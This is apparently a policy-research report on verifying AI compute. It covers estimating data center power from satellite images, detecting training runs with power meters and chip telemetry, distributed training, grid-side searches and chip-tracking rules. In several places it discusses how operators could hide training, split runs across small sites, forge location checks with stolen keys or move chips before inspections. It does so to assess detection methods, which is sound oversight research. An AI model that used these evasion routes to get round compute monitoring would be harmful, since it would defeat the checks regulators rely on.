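The model was even more accurate for a Google building in Omaha. It estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts for seven cooling towers, compared with about 212 megawatts calculated from the water flow in a permit document. Where Epoch AI had another reference figure, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of it. These comparisons somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI tuned it using the same reference data. Epoch AI thinks its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, so an estimate of 300 megawatts represents a range of roughly 215 to 420. In theory, the actual cooling capacity could be half or twice the model's estimate.

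Misidentified equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers on a Microsoft building in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings pose the opposite problem, since they have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

### Ajman and Memphis from above

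FAS used satellite images to check Khazna's announcements about a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In October 2024 Khazna announced the project and said that it had broken ground, which images confirmed. On 21 April 2025 it announced that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, with bare ground at the eastern end, and FAS judges that the steelwork was only nearing completion around August. FAS acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the opening date also slipped. Khazna had first promised operation by the third quarter of 2025, and by April 2025 it expected to complete the initial phase in December 2026.

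Khazna's announcements made the project look further along than it was. That error is less serious for an overseer than the one in Memphis, where Colossus started up months earlier than the chamber of commerce had expected. Independent images could help correct both errors.

At Colossus, FAS used images to identify equipment at a finished site. The city's utility, MLGW, had published the positions of two substations, and an image from October 2025 shows a third to the southeast. It is about the same size as one MLGW had planned for 150 megawatts, so FAS inferred a similar capacity. MLGW had already announced in May that it was building a substation for another 150 megawatts, so the inference is mainly a successful test of the method.

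The cooling equipment at Colossus supported an estimate of about 200 to 500 megawatts. The published capacity of 300 megawatts is within that range, but the range is wide. At the original ratio of 150 megawatts to 100,000 H100s, it corresponds to about 130,000 to 330,000 chips.

A site's cooling can also change while its chips stay in place. When xAI was replacing chillers with cooling towers in September 2025, Epoch AI lowered its estimate for the site from 276,000 H100-equivalents to 209,000, then restored it in November. Most of the chips dropped from the estimate were probably still in the building.

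### Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia

Outsiders studying American sites can use permits, utility statements and posts by Elon Musk. Cottier and Bye (2026) applied Epoch AI's method to a site where such material is scarcer in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. Huawei, China's largest AI chip developer, has a campus at Horinger with three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The buildings in the northern zone have far fewer cooling towers than the others, so they probably don't house powerful AI chips, and Cottier and Bye left them out. The four remaining buildings could supply an estimated 286 megawatts of IT power.

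The images also showed signs that buildings were in use. In one image, water vapour seems to be rising from a cooling tower. In another, the fans have coloured "ghosts" because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, and the blades moved in between. By August 2026, three of the four buildings were running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates their power at 170 megawatts, assuming that about 76% of the racks are in use, which is the reported rate for the area.

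No image could show which chips were inside, so Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the models it was selling about four months earlier. They estimated a total of 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips. Together these amount to about 81,000 H100-equivalents (90% range 36,000 to 141,000), or 7% of Colossus 2's total.

In 8-bit arithmetic, that range runs from about 7 × 10¹⁹ to 2.8 × 10²⁰ operations per second, which includes the 10²⁰ reporting threshold in the revoked American order. Outsiders can therefore be confident that Horinger is a large AI site, but they cannot tell whether it would have had to be reported.

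### What images reveal about chips

According to FAS, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because analysts have difficulty determining from them the number of chips, their type and the power they consume. The FAS author replies that images cannot reveal indoor hardware but are still valuable for verifying construction and roughly estimating capacity.

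Horinger and Colossus 2 suggest that Heim and Pilz were too pessimistic about power and right about chips. Analysts can now estimate a site's power capacity fairly well from its cooling, though not how much of it the operator is using at any moment. They still have to learn the type of chip from sales records or company statements, and the type greatly affects a site's computing power. If Huawei could fill Horinger's 170 megawatts with the chips in the first cluster at Colossus 2, the site would have about 198,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000.

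Outsiders can check a threshold in megawatts, which several of the 2026 disclosure bills use, much more easily than one in operations per second. An authority could use megawatts to choose which sites to look into, then ask their owners about the chips.

### Confirming a known site and finding an unknown one

All these studies began with a known location. FAS considers daylight satellite images poorly suited to identifying data centers from scratch because the buildings can look too generic. An image of Ajman from 3 May 2024, more than five months before Khazna announced the project, shows two clearings with vehicles and materials, but nobody looking at them then could have told that a data center was coming.

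A vague clue can be enough to find a site, though. Epoch AI learned from the *New York Times* that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi, and read that some were in Madison County. Researchers found freshly cleared land there and recognised the buildings because they looked like those on Amazon's campus in Indiana. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, they also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

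Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* explains that the United States has no downloadable public list of planned data centers, and that developers use holding companies to hide their identities for as long as they can. Meta, for example, has used the name Wildcat LLC. So neighbours may see an enormous building go up without knowing whose it is.

Searching without any clue to a cluster's location would be expensive, but not absurdly so. At the lowest price FAS gives, about $15 per square kilometre, one set of commercial images of all of Tennessee would cost about $1.6 million. Telling data centers apart from other large buildings would be harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test by Joshua Clymer in which an image classifier recognised every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. That is encouraging for large sites, but a nationwide search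 would also need very few false alarms.

A data center of around 10 megawatts stands out partly because few buildings its size have a cooling tower. It can fit into about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. The old Electrolux factory covers about four times that upper limit and already had a cooling tower before xAI arrived, so the tower was not a sign of an AI data center. Electricity records can be ambiguous too, because cryptocurrency mines also draw a steady load around the clock, and some American ones reach 500 megawatts.

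### What the 15% figure means

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten reported that Epoch AI's catalogue had located the facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. This figure doesn't show that the other 85% are hidden.

The percentage dates from November 2025, when the catalogue covered only 13 sites, all in the United States. Epoch AI estimated that these sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then. Koopmanschap and Barten combined this share with a later total, which counts chips of different speeds rather than H100-equivalents. They note that the catalogue targeted only large facilities and that a comprehensive search would find more.

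By September 2026 Epoch AI had expanded the catalogue to 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute, and the latest estimate is 46%. Since large sites usually take more than a year to build, many of the additions must have been standing or under construction, but not yet catalogued, when the figure was 15%.

Even the newer figure isn't a detection rate, which would require a complete list of large sites, including those Epoch AI missed. Many of the remaining chips may be in data centers below 100 megawatts, which matter less individually but could add up to a great deal of computing power. The coverage figures do give a rough minimum for what a small research institute can locate from mostly public sources, but they don't measure how well it could find a site whose owner was trying to hide it.

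### Could a builder keep a large site secret?

Epoch AI argues convincingly that a gigawatt project has too much visible equipment to hide easily and too many workers, from many organisations, to vet thoroughly. But a developer can train a frontier model at a much smaller site. The first 100,000 H100s at Colossus needed about 139 megawatts of IT power by Epoch AI's estimate. With the newer chips at Colossus 2, the same computing speed takes about 86 megawatts. A smaller site needs fewer workers and fewer chillers, and if it is built in four months, the workers have less time to talk about it before the chips are running.

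Governments also have options that a company in Tennessee lacks. For example, a government hiding its own data center could let it discharge its heat into a river as hot water, which American law regulates. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site as large as the original Colossus would be difficult to hide, though they can't rule it out. They also estimate that about a million chips remain unaccounted for worldwide, which puts a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

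Horinger is good evidence that outsiders can measure a Chinese site, but weak evidence that they would notice a secret one. Huawei wasn't hiding Horinger. Work there began after an official ceremony, and a local government announced the completion of one of the buildings. Epoch AI's view is the better guide for commercial developers, who have investors to impress and neighbours to deal with, but an international agreement would have to plan for sites built in secret.

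### How often does anyone look?

A satellite archive is useful for early warning only if somebody obtains and analyses an image in time. Epoch AI's public logs give an idea of how long this takes.

| Site | Longest gap between image descriptions in the log | Latest image to page update |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | 316 days (April 2024 to March 2025) | 1 day |
| Colossus 2 | 192 days (February to September 2025) | 50 days |
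| Horinger | 505 days (October 2023 to February 2025) | 78 days |

xAI built Colossus and doubled it during the gap in the first row. The log lists five high-resolution images, and they all seem to date from March 2025 or later. Epoch AI launched its catalogue only in November 2025, so it had to reconstruct the early stages afterwards, and it may have analysed some images before the page updates in the last column. Still, for much of each project, the best public record has no description of the site at all.

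Free high-resolution images can be even more out of date. In July 2024, MLGW marked the substations at Colossus on a Google Earth image from April 2023, a year before xAI started work.

An authority could do much better without new technology. Weekly images of all 99 sites now in the catalogue would cost about $5 million a year at $1,000 per image. Each site would be photographed about 17 times during a 122-day build, if clouds allowed. Analysts would also have to work quickly, since a 78-day delay would use up almost two-thirds of the build.

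Even weekly images would have given little warning of Colossus, because xAI started with a finished building. At Ajman, an analyst could watch work on the ground, foundations, steel and roof for more than a year before the data center could open. In Memphis, the existing walls and roof hid the work inside. Newer satellites that measure heat, such as HotSat-2, launched in March 2026 with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, could confirm that a cluster is operating. They would not give advance notice, because a building warms up only once the chips are running.

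The new road at Colossus could have served any factory. An analyst already watching that site every week might have recognised a data center when the gas turbines arrived. That was a few weeks before training began, and the chamber of commerce had already announced the project.

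## Can a large training run be recognised from outside?

An authority that knows of a large cluster still doesn't know who is using it, or whether they are training a model or serving one to users. Training produces a distinctive pattern in a site's power use, and in simulations a fairly simple meter can detect it within minutes. However, nobody has published a test of this at anything near the scale of Colossus, and a developer can split a run among many sites or rent a cluster someone else built.

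### The rhythm of a training run

When a company serves a model, requests arrive at irregular times. Different servers are busy at different moments, so the ups and downs in their power use partly cancel out.

Training is much more regular. In each step, every chip works through its share of the data and calculates how the model should change. The chips then exchange and combine their results before starting the next step together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models data center power with steps of about a second and a drop of about 30% while the chips communicate. Because the chips slow down together, if they draw 100 megawatts in total, demand could fall by 30 megawatts and recover about once a second.

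### What a power meter could detect

Kimpson and colleagues asked whether a meter on a data center's incoming power supply could detect this rhythm. They had no recordings from a real facility, so they simulated one that was either training or serving a large model, with a few smaller jobs in the background.

The method divides a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly the power oscillates at each frequency. It then looks for an oscillation that persists from frame to frame, even if it gradually speeds up or slows down. The oscillation from real training changes speed because every step has to wait for the slowest chip, and chips sometimes overheat or develop faults.

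The alarm was set to go off for 1% of the recordings without a large training run. At that setting, the method detected at least 96% of training runs whose operators did not try to hide them. A simpler test that looks for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs when the rhythm was perfectly steady, but only 23% when it drifted moderately.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. One reading a second is too slow because it can fall at the same point in every cycle and make the load look steady. In the simulations, detection dropped to 33% at that rate.

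A 1% false-alarm rate would be a nuisance in practice, because a data center that only serves users would set off about three false alarms over the 288 five-minute periods in a day. Combining evidence from many periods reduces this problem. In a day-long version of the test, only 3 of 2,000 simulated sites without a large run set off an alarm.

Operators can make their training harder to detect, but in these tests they couldn't hide it reliably. The most effective method that Kimpson and colleagues found hid training in 73% of five-minute recordings, but over a whole day the meter still detected 87% of such runs. In a small experiment, the same method also took 93% more compute to train an equally good model. Other methods may work better, since the researchers tested only some of the possibilities.

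If a meter like this works on real sites, it would be fast enough even for Colossus. In five minutes, 100,000 H100s perform only about a thousandth of the computation needed to reach the EU's training threshold. An authority could therefore learn of a run almost as soon as it started, without relying on the developer.

To detect training from a site's power use, an authority would first need access to the site, because the method requires a tamper-evident meter that covers the whole supply. In 2024 Colossus drew power from both the grid and gas turbines, so a meter on the grid connection alone would have measured only part of the load. An alarm also doesn't prove that anyone is training a model, because some other jobs, such as running a finished model on a large batch of questions, use power in a similar pattern. And an authority can't use the meter to work out how many FLOP a run will take.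 The meter would be most useful at a site whose operator has declared that it does no large-scale training, where an alarm would justify an inspection.

### What readings from the chips add

A monitor with access to the chips can gather more evidence. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier on nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature, memory use and the rate of data transfer. The classifier takes these readings once a second and doesn't need access to the model, its data or its code.

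Energy use helps outsiders recognise training. During training, a model first makes predictions about a text, then works backwards to calculate corrections. The second step takes about twice as much arithmetic as the first, so training on a text takes about three times as much computation as just processing it.

In 1,404 test runs on nine kinds of chips, from a laptop processor to Nvidia's B200, the classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It wrongly flagged about 3% of non-training samples. Its accuracy was between 43% and 87% against the hardest disguises, which were new to it and designed using knowledge of its inner workings.

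This approach suits a cloud company that wants to know what its customers are doing, because the customers don't control the underlying machines. An owner running its own cluster could falsify the readings. To use the classifier there, an authority would need chips with protected readings, a secure channel for transmitting the readings and software that the owner can't replace. Rahman and Tajdari treat the hardware needed to guarantee all this as something engineers still have to build.

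### From eight chips to 100,000

The largest machines in the classifier tests had eight chips, while the original Colossus had 100,000. If all of its 12,500 eight-chip servers were serving users and the classifier had a 3% error rate, it would wrongly flag about 380 of them as training. An authority could look for thousands of servers flagged together, but nobody has shown how the errors would be distributed in a real cluster.

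Kimpson and colleagues did not test a cluster. Published measurements support their model of the power used in training, but they had to devise the model of the power used in serving themselves and haven't checked it against recordings. They used a single chip to measure the overhead of hiding training, with an AI model of 30 million parameters (adjustable numbers), which is tiny by frontier standards. They plan to study many real chips with an external meter but don't yet have the equipment.

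There is some reason to expect that the rhythm of a training run will be easier to detect at a large cluster than at a small one. If 100,000 chips slow down at the same moment, the dip in power draw is 100,000 times as large as for one chip. Unrelated fluctuations partly cancel out and grow only with the square root of the number of chips, or about 316 times. This is a good reason to test a meter at a working data center, but it is not enough to base a treaty on.

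### Training at many sites at once

A meter or classifier is useful only at a site the authority already watches. Distributed training lets a developer split a run among sites that are each too small to attract attention.

Newer training methods make it practical to split a training run across several sites because they need much less communication. Each site trains its own copy of the model on different data for many steps. The sites then exchange compressed records of how their copies have changed, combine them and continue from the same updated model. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that the sites training the model INTELLECT-1 over the internet synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

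Google researchers have developed the idea further. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets a run continue when some of the hardware fails. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a model with 12 billion parameters trained this way in four regions of the United States did as well on standard tests as one trained in a single data center. The links between the regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The draft American reporting rule of 2024 would have counted separate buildings as one cluster only if the network between them was faster than 300 gigabits per second.

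*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates a developer who uses only sites of up to 16 H100-equivalents, the size at which the strictest proposal would start monitoring. The developer has ordinary internet connections and up to two years to train a model.

| Training threshold | Estimated cost of the hardware |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (lowest proposed international ceiling) | $1.6 million |
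| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU) | $31 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (California) | $3.8 billion |

The first two figures are worrying, because many companies could afford them. The third is much less worrying. It pays for about 75,000 H100s at some 4,700 sites, and the resulting model would be only as good as one trained with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a single cluster. The original Colossus could do that much computation in about six days. Small hidden sites are therefore a much bigger problem for enforcing a low limit on training compute than for overseeing frontier training.

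SpaceX's experience suggests that even large sites are hard to combine. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that the company ran into delays when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to two campuses more than ten miles away. An ageing network and a mixture of chip generations added to the delays. SpaceX was probably attempting tightly synchronised training, which is harder to do across separate sites than Google's method. Still, SpaceX is one of the best-funded builders in the world, and it chose to rent the site out.

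Mueller, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), takes the most sceptical position, calling AI compute "just distributed computing". On this view, governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure. That seems too strong while distributed training carries such large penalties at frontier scale. But those penalties are shrinking, and frontier training runs could become less visible within a decade, according to the same paper.

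Distributed training in principle weakens training thresholds less than it weakens cluster thresholds, because training thresholds count a run's computation wherever it takes place. However, the authority will have difficulty detecting a run that the developer doesn't report.

### Searching the grid for small sites

Small sites still need electricity. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimated how many of them an American authority could find from electricity data. The study covers sites of 16 to 2,048 H100s, a range mostly or entirely below the size that satellites can reliably detect.

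Including cooling, 16 H100s draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 average American households. Parshall concludes that even a site this small could not run unnoticed on a household's meter. A site with its own commercial meter would also stand out, because its power draw is nearly constant. In one set of measurements, only 6 of 796 larger commercial buildings had such a steady load. Most American businesses already have smart meters that can supply the data for this analysis. These meters take readings only every 15 minutes or every hour, often enough to measure average load but far too rarely to detect the rhythm of training.

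Utilities have found loads of this size before. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers stole electricity at up to about 4,000 sites, and Parshall estimates that each site used 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility cut the theft by more than 80% by comparing readings from different parts of its network.

Electricity data alone can't reveal a small site that shares a meter with a much larger user. Parshall counts about 235,000 places in the United States that could host 16 chips in this way, but fewer than 1,000 that could host 2,048. To find them, the authority would have to send inspectors. If it visits n of N possible hosts at random, and k of them contain part of the run, its chance of finding nothing is about:

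(1 − n/N)ᵏ

If a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is spread across 131 sites of 16 chips each, inspectors would need to make about 5,300 visits, or some 2,650 a year for two years, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one site. The table gives the number of inspections needed each year for the same chance over two years.

| Size of the run | 16 chips per site | 128 chips per site | 2,048 chips per site |
|---|---|---|---|
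| 10²⁵ FLOP | 24,112 (13 sites) | 8,239 (2 sites) | 329 (1 site) |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2,649 (131 sites) | 1,627 (18 sites) | 329 (1 site) |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 267 (1,313 sites) | 181 (174 sites) | 77 (12 sites) |

Larger training runs are easier to find because they need more sites, and inspectors have to find only one. If small sites can also be hidden at the very largest users of electricity, finding a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 40,000 inspections a year, and finding one of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 6,700. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

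A developer would gain little by finishing in four and a half months instead of two years, because it would need more than five times as many sites, making each inspection more likely to succeed. By the same formula, detecting a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would still take about 2,700 inspections a year.

These numbers depend heavily on the assumed efficiency of distributed training. Parshall's estimate for 10²⁶ FLOP is 131 sites, while the estimate in Rahman's study is 4,700, although both used versions of the same simulator. Parshall changed parts of the simulator and assumed internet links ten times as fast. The inspection figures also assume that inspectors never overlook a site they visit, and that the authority can trust the data from utilities.

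More importantly for a builder like xAI, the study leaves out power generated off the grid. Colossus 2 ran without a grid connection for about its first year. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of gas capacity that companies plan to build for their own data centers. Large plants of this kind are easy to see, since outsiders were able to count the turbines in Memphis, so the omission matters mainly for smaller sites.

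### When the tenant changes

By mid-2026, ownership of the Memphis clusters did not reliably indicate who was using them. xAI merged into SpaceX in February, as Alderson (2026) notes in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, and the combined company then began renting capacity to other AI developers.

| Customer | Site | Terms and use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All of Colossus 1, and part of Colossus 2 | Colossus 1 to serve users of its Claude models |
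| Google | Mainly Colossus 2 | $920 million a month |
| Reflection AI | Colossus 2 | $150 million a month, for training |
| Cursor | Colossus 2 | SpaceX was acquiring the company in June |

The evidence is strongest for Anthropic. Both parties to the Colossus 1 agreement announced it, in statements quoted in 512 Pixels' *Anthropic Taking Over All Capacity of xAl’s First Memphis Data Center*. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) puts the site's capacity at more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 chips, which Anthropic was to receive within the month. Scott's *SpaceX Becomes A "Neo Cloud" Landlord* (2026) reports that Anthropic also had capacity at Colossus 2.

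The figure for Google's rent comes from a SpaceX filing that Kowalski (2026) describes in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*. The location of the computing power it rents is less certain, since it rests on a Wccftech report that the deal is mainly for Colossus 2. TechBriefly (2026) lists Cursor among SpaceX's earlier customers. Microsoft may also have been interested, since The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm* reports talks over the summer, but this isn't evidence that Microsoft used either site.

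xAI built the Colossus 1 cluster to train Grok, but after Anthropic's arrival it served Claude, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. A site can also change from serving to training, and neither change requires construction.

Reflection shows how a new frontier developer could appear in this way. *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as a startup barely two years old. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reported on 22 June that it was getting immediate access to chips at Colossus 2 and would start full payments on 1 July. At an assumed price of $5 to $10 per chip per hour, $150 million a month rents about 20,000 to 40,000 chips. If each is as fast as 2.5 H100s, Reflection has between half and all of the computing speed of the original Colossus.

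If Reflection used all those chips to train one model, it could pass 10²⁶ FLOP in four to eight weeks, or by the end of August. A builder as fast as xAI would need about five months from the start of work on a site to do the same. The public learned of the deal nine days before the full payments began, but an authority watching for new buildings would not have detected it.

Tenancies can also end quickly. After the first three months, either Reflection or SpaceX can cancel with 90 days' notice. Anthropic's terms with SpaceX have already changed. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares SpaceX's June prospectus with Anthropic's October filing and finds that the monthly rent would rise from $1.25 billion to about $3.1 billion at full delivery, and that the earliest date for giving notice had moved from August 2026 to January 2027. These details are public because both companies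 were selling shares to the public. A private landlord could keep similar contracts secret.

A rule that requires only owners to report their clusters would therefore miss Reflection. The simplest remedy is to make the landlord report every large tenant before handing over the chips, since the landlord already knows who the tenant is and how much capacity it is getting. The notice would cost very little, and it could come weeks ahead if the companies sign the lease early enough.

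Landlord reports would work less well if a developer rented from several companies and stayed below the reporting threshold at each. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* warns that this is hard to detect unless cloud companies share information. An authority that received all their reports could add up each customer's capacity itself, if the customer used the same name everywhere.

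## Does tracking chips give earlier warning than watching buildings?

Tracking chips probably gives earlier warning than watching buildings when the builder is as fast as xAI. A company can order chips before it has chosen a building, and a record of xAI's orders might have given an authority two to six months' notice of the work on Colossus in Memphis. When a company builds on empty land, though, it usually starts clearing the site before it orders the chips. Most of the chip tracking that Congress and the Commerce Department are now working on applies only abroad, so it would not have covered Colossus.

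### The argument for following the chips

Scher and Thiergart argue that authorities checking an international agreement should track AI chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on searches for data centers. A government could split a training run among clusters of 5,000 chips. Each cluster would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. They cite an estimate that the world already has around 500 data centers above 10 megawatts. More than 80% of the power that data centers use goes to work other than AI, so inspectors would visit many buildings that contain no AI chips.

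Some of those buildings also run classified government networks, and their owners would not want foreign inspectors inside. Chips are closer to what an agreement would regulate, and counting them at the source would require monitoring fewer than 20 factories. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if authorities followed every new chip through testing and packaging to a monitored site, they would need to search for hidden clusters only once, when the agreement began.

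Scher and Thiergart would also watch data centers, and think this may be enough for domestic rules, where there is less reason to expect determined cheating. Colossus complicates that view because the public heard of it only a month or two before training began, even though xAI was a domestic company that advertised its cluster.

### How early was the order for Colossus?

xAI has not published the dates of its chip orders, so any estimate has to work backwards from the deliveries. The first rack reached Memphis 19 days before training began, probably between 12 June and 12 July 2024. This was 40 to 70 days after work on the site started, which gives:

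notice before site work = time from order to first rack − (40 to 70 days)

Orders for tens of thousands of chips generally take tens of weeks. If xAI waited 20 weeks for its first rack, it placed the order between 24 January and 23 February, 70 to 100 days before site work. If it waited 30 weeks, it placed the order 140 to 170 days before site work. In both cases, an authority that could see the orders would have known of them before xAI began talks with Memphis officials in March. If the wait was only ten weeks, the order came at most a month before site work.

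The chips that xAI took over from Tesla complicate this estimate because Nvidia's sales record would have listed them under Tesla's name. If owners had to report a transfer only when the hardware moved, and these chips came with the first racks, the authority would have learned of the transfer on 12 June at the earliest, a week after the chamber of commerce publicly announced the project. A useful register would therefore have to include agreements to buy or transfer chips as well as deliveries.

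An order also doesn't show where the chips will go, but the authority knows whom to ask, which makes this less of a drawback for early warning. In February 2024, for example, calling xAI would have been more useful than looking at a satellite image of an old factory.

### Four ways to keep track of a chip

| Method | What it reveals | Who must cooperate | How soon it could exist | How it can fail |
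|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register of sales and transfers | Who owns which chips and where they should be | Sellers and every later owner | Within months of a new rule, since it needs no new technology | Shell companies and unreported resales |
| Reports by chip and server makers | How many chips exist and who first bought them | A few chip companies and many server makers | About three months, judging by Commerce's 2024 survey of AI developers | Sales through partners go missing |
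| Location checks by the chip | Roughly where a running chip is | The chip's designer and its operator | Basic versions soon, tamper-resistant ones probably in years | Stolen keys, or chips kept offline |
| Inspections | Which chips are in a building | The owner and, abroad, the government | At once, where inspectors have access | The owner moves chips before a visit |

The first two methods work best together. The number of chips the makers report should equal the number in the register, plus those still in stock or that owners have scrapped. If it doesn't, some chips are missing.

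A location check works because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to travel both ways, so a reply after t milliseconds means the chip is at most 150 × t kilometres away. If a server in Singapore gets its answer in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres and can't be in mainland China. An operator can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't speed it up to make the chip seem closer. However, someone who extracted the key could put it in another computer near the server and ship the chip anywhere. Scher and Thiergart see this as the method's main weakness.

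These checks are better at catching smugglers than at giving early warning. A chip can respond to a check only after someone has installed it and switched it on, which in Memphis happened after the public announcement. Checks could still have shown how fast the cluster was growing.

Inspectors could immediately start counting the chips in each data center and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. This would also be too late to warn of a new cluster, but it is the most direct way to check the register.

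### Washington is tracking chips abroad

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, is the main American proposal for tracking chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify whether a chip has been diverted to a prohibited destination.

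The bill's requirement may be less demanding than it sounds. Inspections, company statements or location signals could each satisfy it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Rehman, who has no legal background, points out that inspections need only be "periodic", so an owner who can predict the next one could move chips out beforehand. The criticism is fair, but Commerce could fix the problem when it writes the rules.

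The industry disagrees about whether the technology is ready. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff told him, though never in writing, that the company could do it. Nvidia hasn't confirmed this, but it does seem to be moving toward tracking. Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) reports that Nvidia will make tracking mandatory for certain foreign customers.

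By early December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to passing but not yet law. The House had passed its version of the annual defense bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026), and lawmakers wanted to add the Act and two other bills on chip exports to the final text. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed and that the text could appear within days. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so passage looks likely. If the one-year deadline survives, the requirement would take effect by about the end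 of 2027.

Commerce has already issued a separate rule, in force since 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt, but the exporter must report the transaction.

The rule also covers rented computing. Exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, less than a hundredth of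 the original Colossus.

Commerce will now receive a report when an American company has chips sent to Malaysia, but neither the Act nor the rule would help an authority learn about chips that a company buys and installs in the United States. Even if both had been in force in 2024, the government would have learned nothing from either measure about Colossus, in Tennessee.

### How many chips did Megaspeed have?

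The inquiry into Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, gives some idea of how well current records work. American officials suspect the company of helping to move Nvidia's most powerful chips to China. The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) summarises a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments. Commerce began its inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on a "no sell" list, and federal agents carried out an on-site check. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation.

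Nobody has proved that Megaspeed diverted chips. *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (Public Trust Tracker, 2026) found no public charges or court filings as of 1 December. Nvidia's position has become more cautious. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told two House committees that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China (Hanson, 2026, *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*). Two days later, he told the Senate only that he had not believed it was doing so (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). At the hearing he accepted that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*), but he was speaking generally, not about Megaspeed.

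The evidence of poor records is stronger than the public evidence of smuggling. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's findings. Nvidia told American officials that Megaspeed had bought 50,000 fewer chips through Nvidia's hardware partners than it actually had. Malaysian trade records also show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it banned all sales to the company. A reseller could have supplied the chips, so the import doesn't prove that Nvidia broke its own ban. But it suggests that blacklisting a buyer doesn't reliably keep chips away from it.

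Nvidia's on-site checks had problems too. In mid-November 2025 the company said its inventory checks had found everything in place, but a month later it said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there. Nvidia told Washington it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

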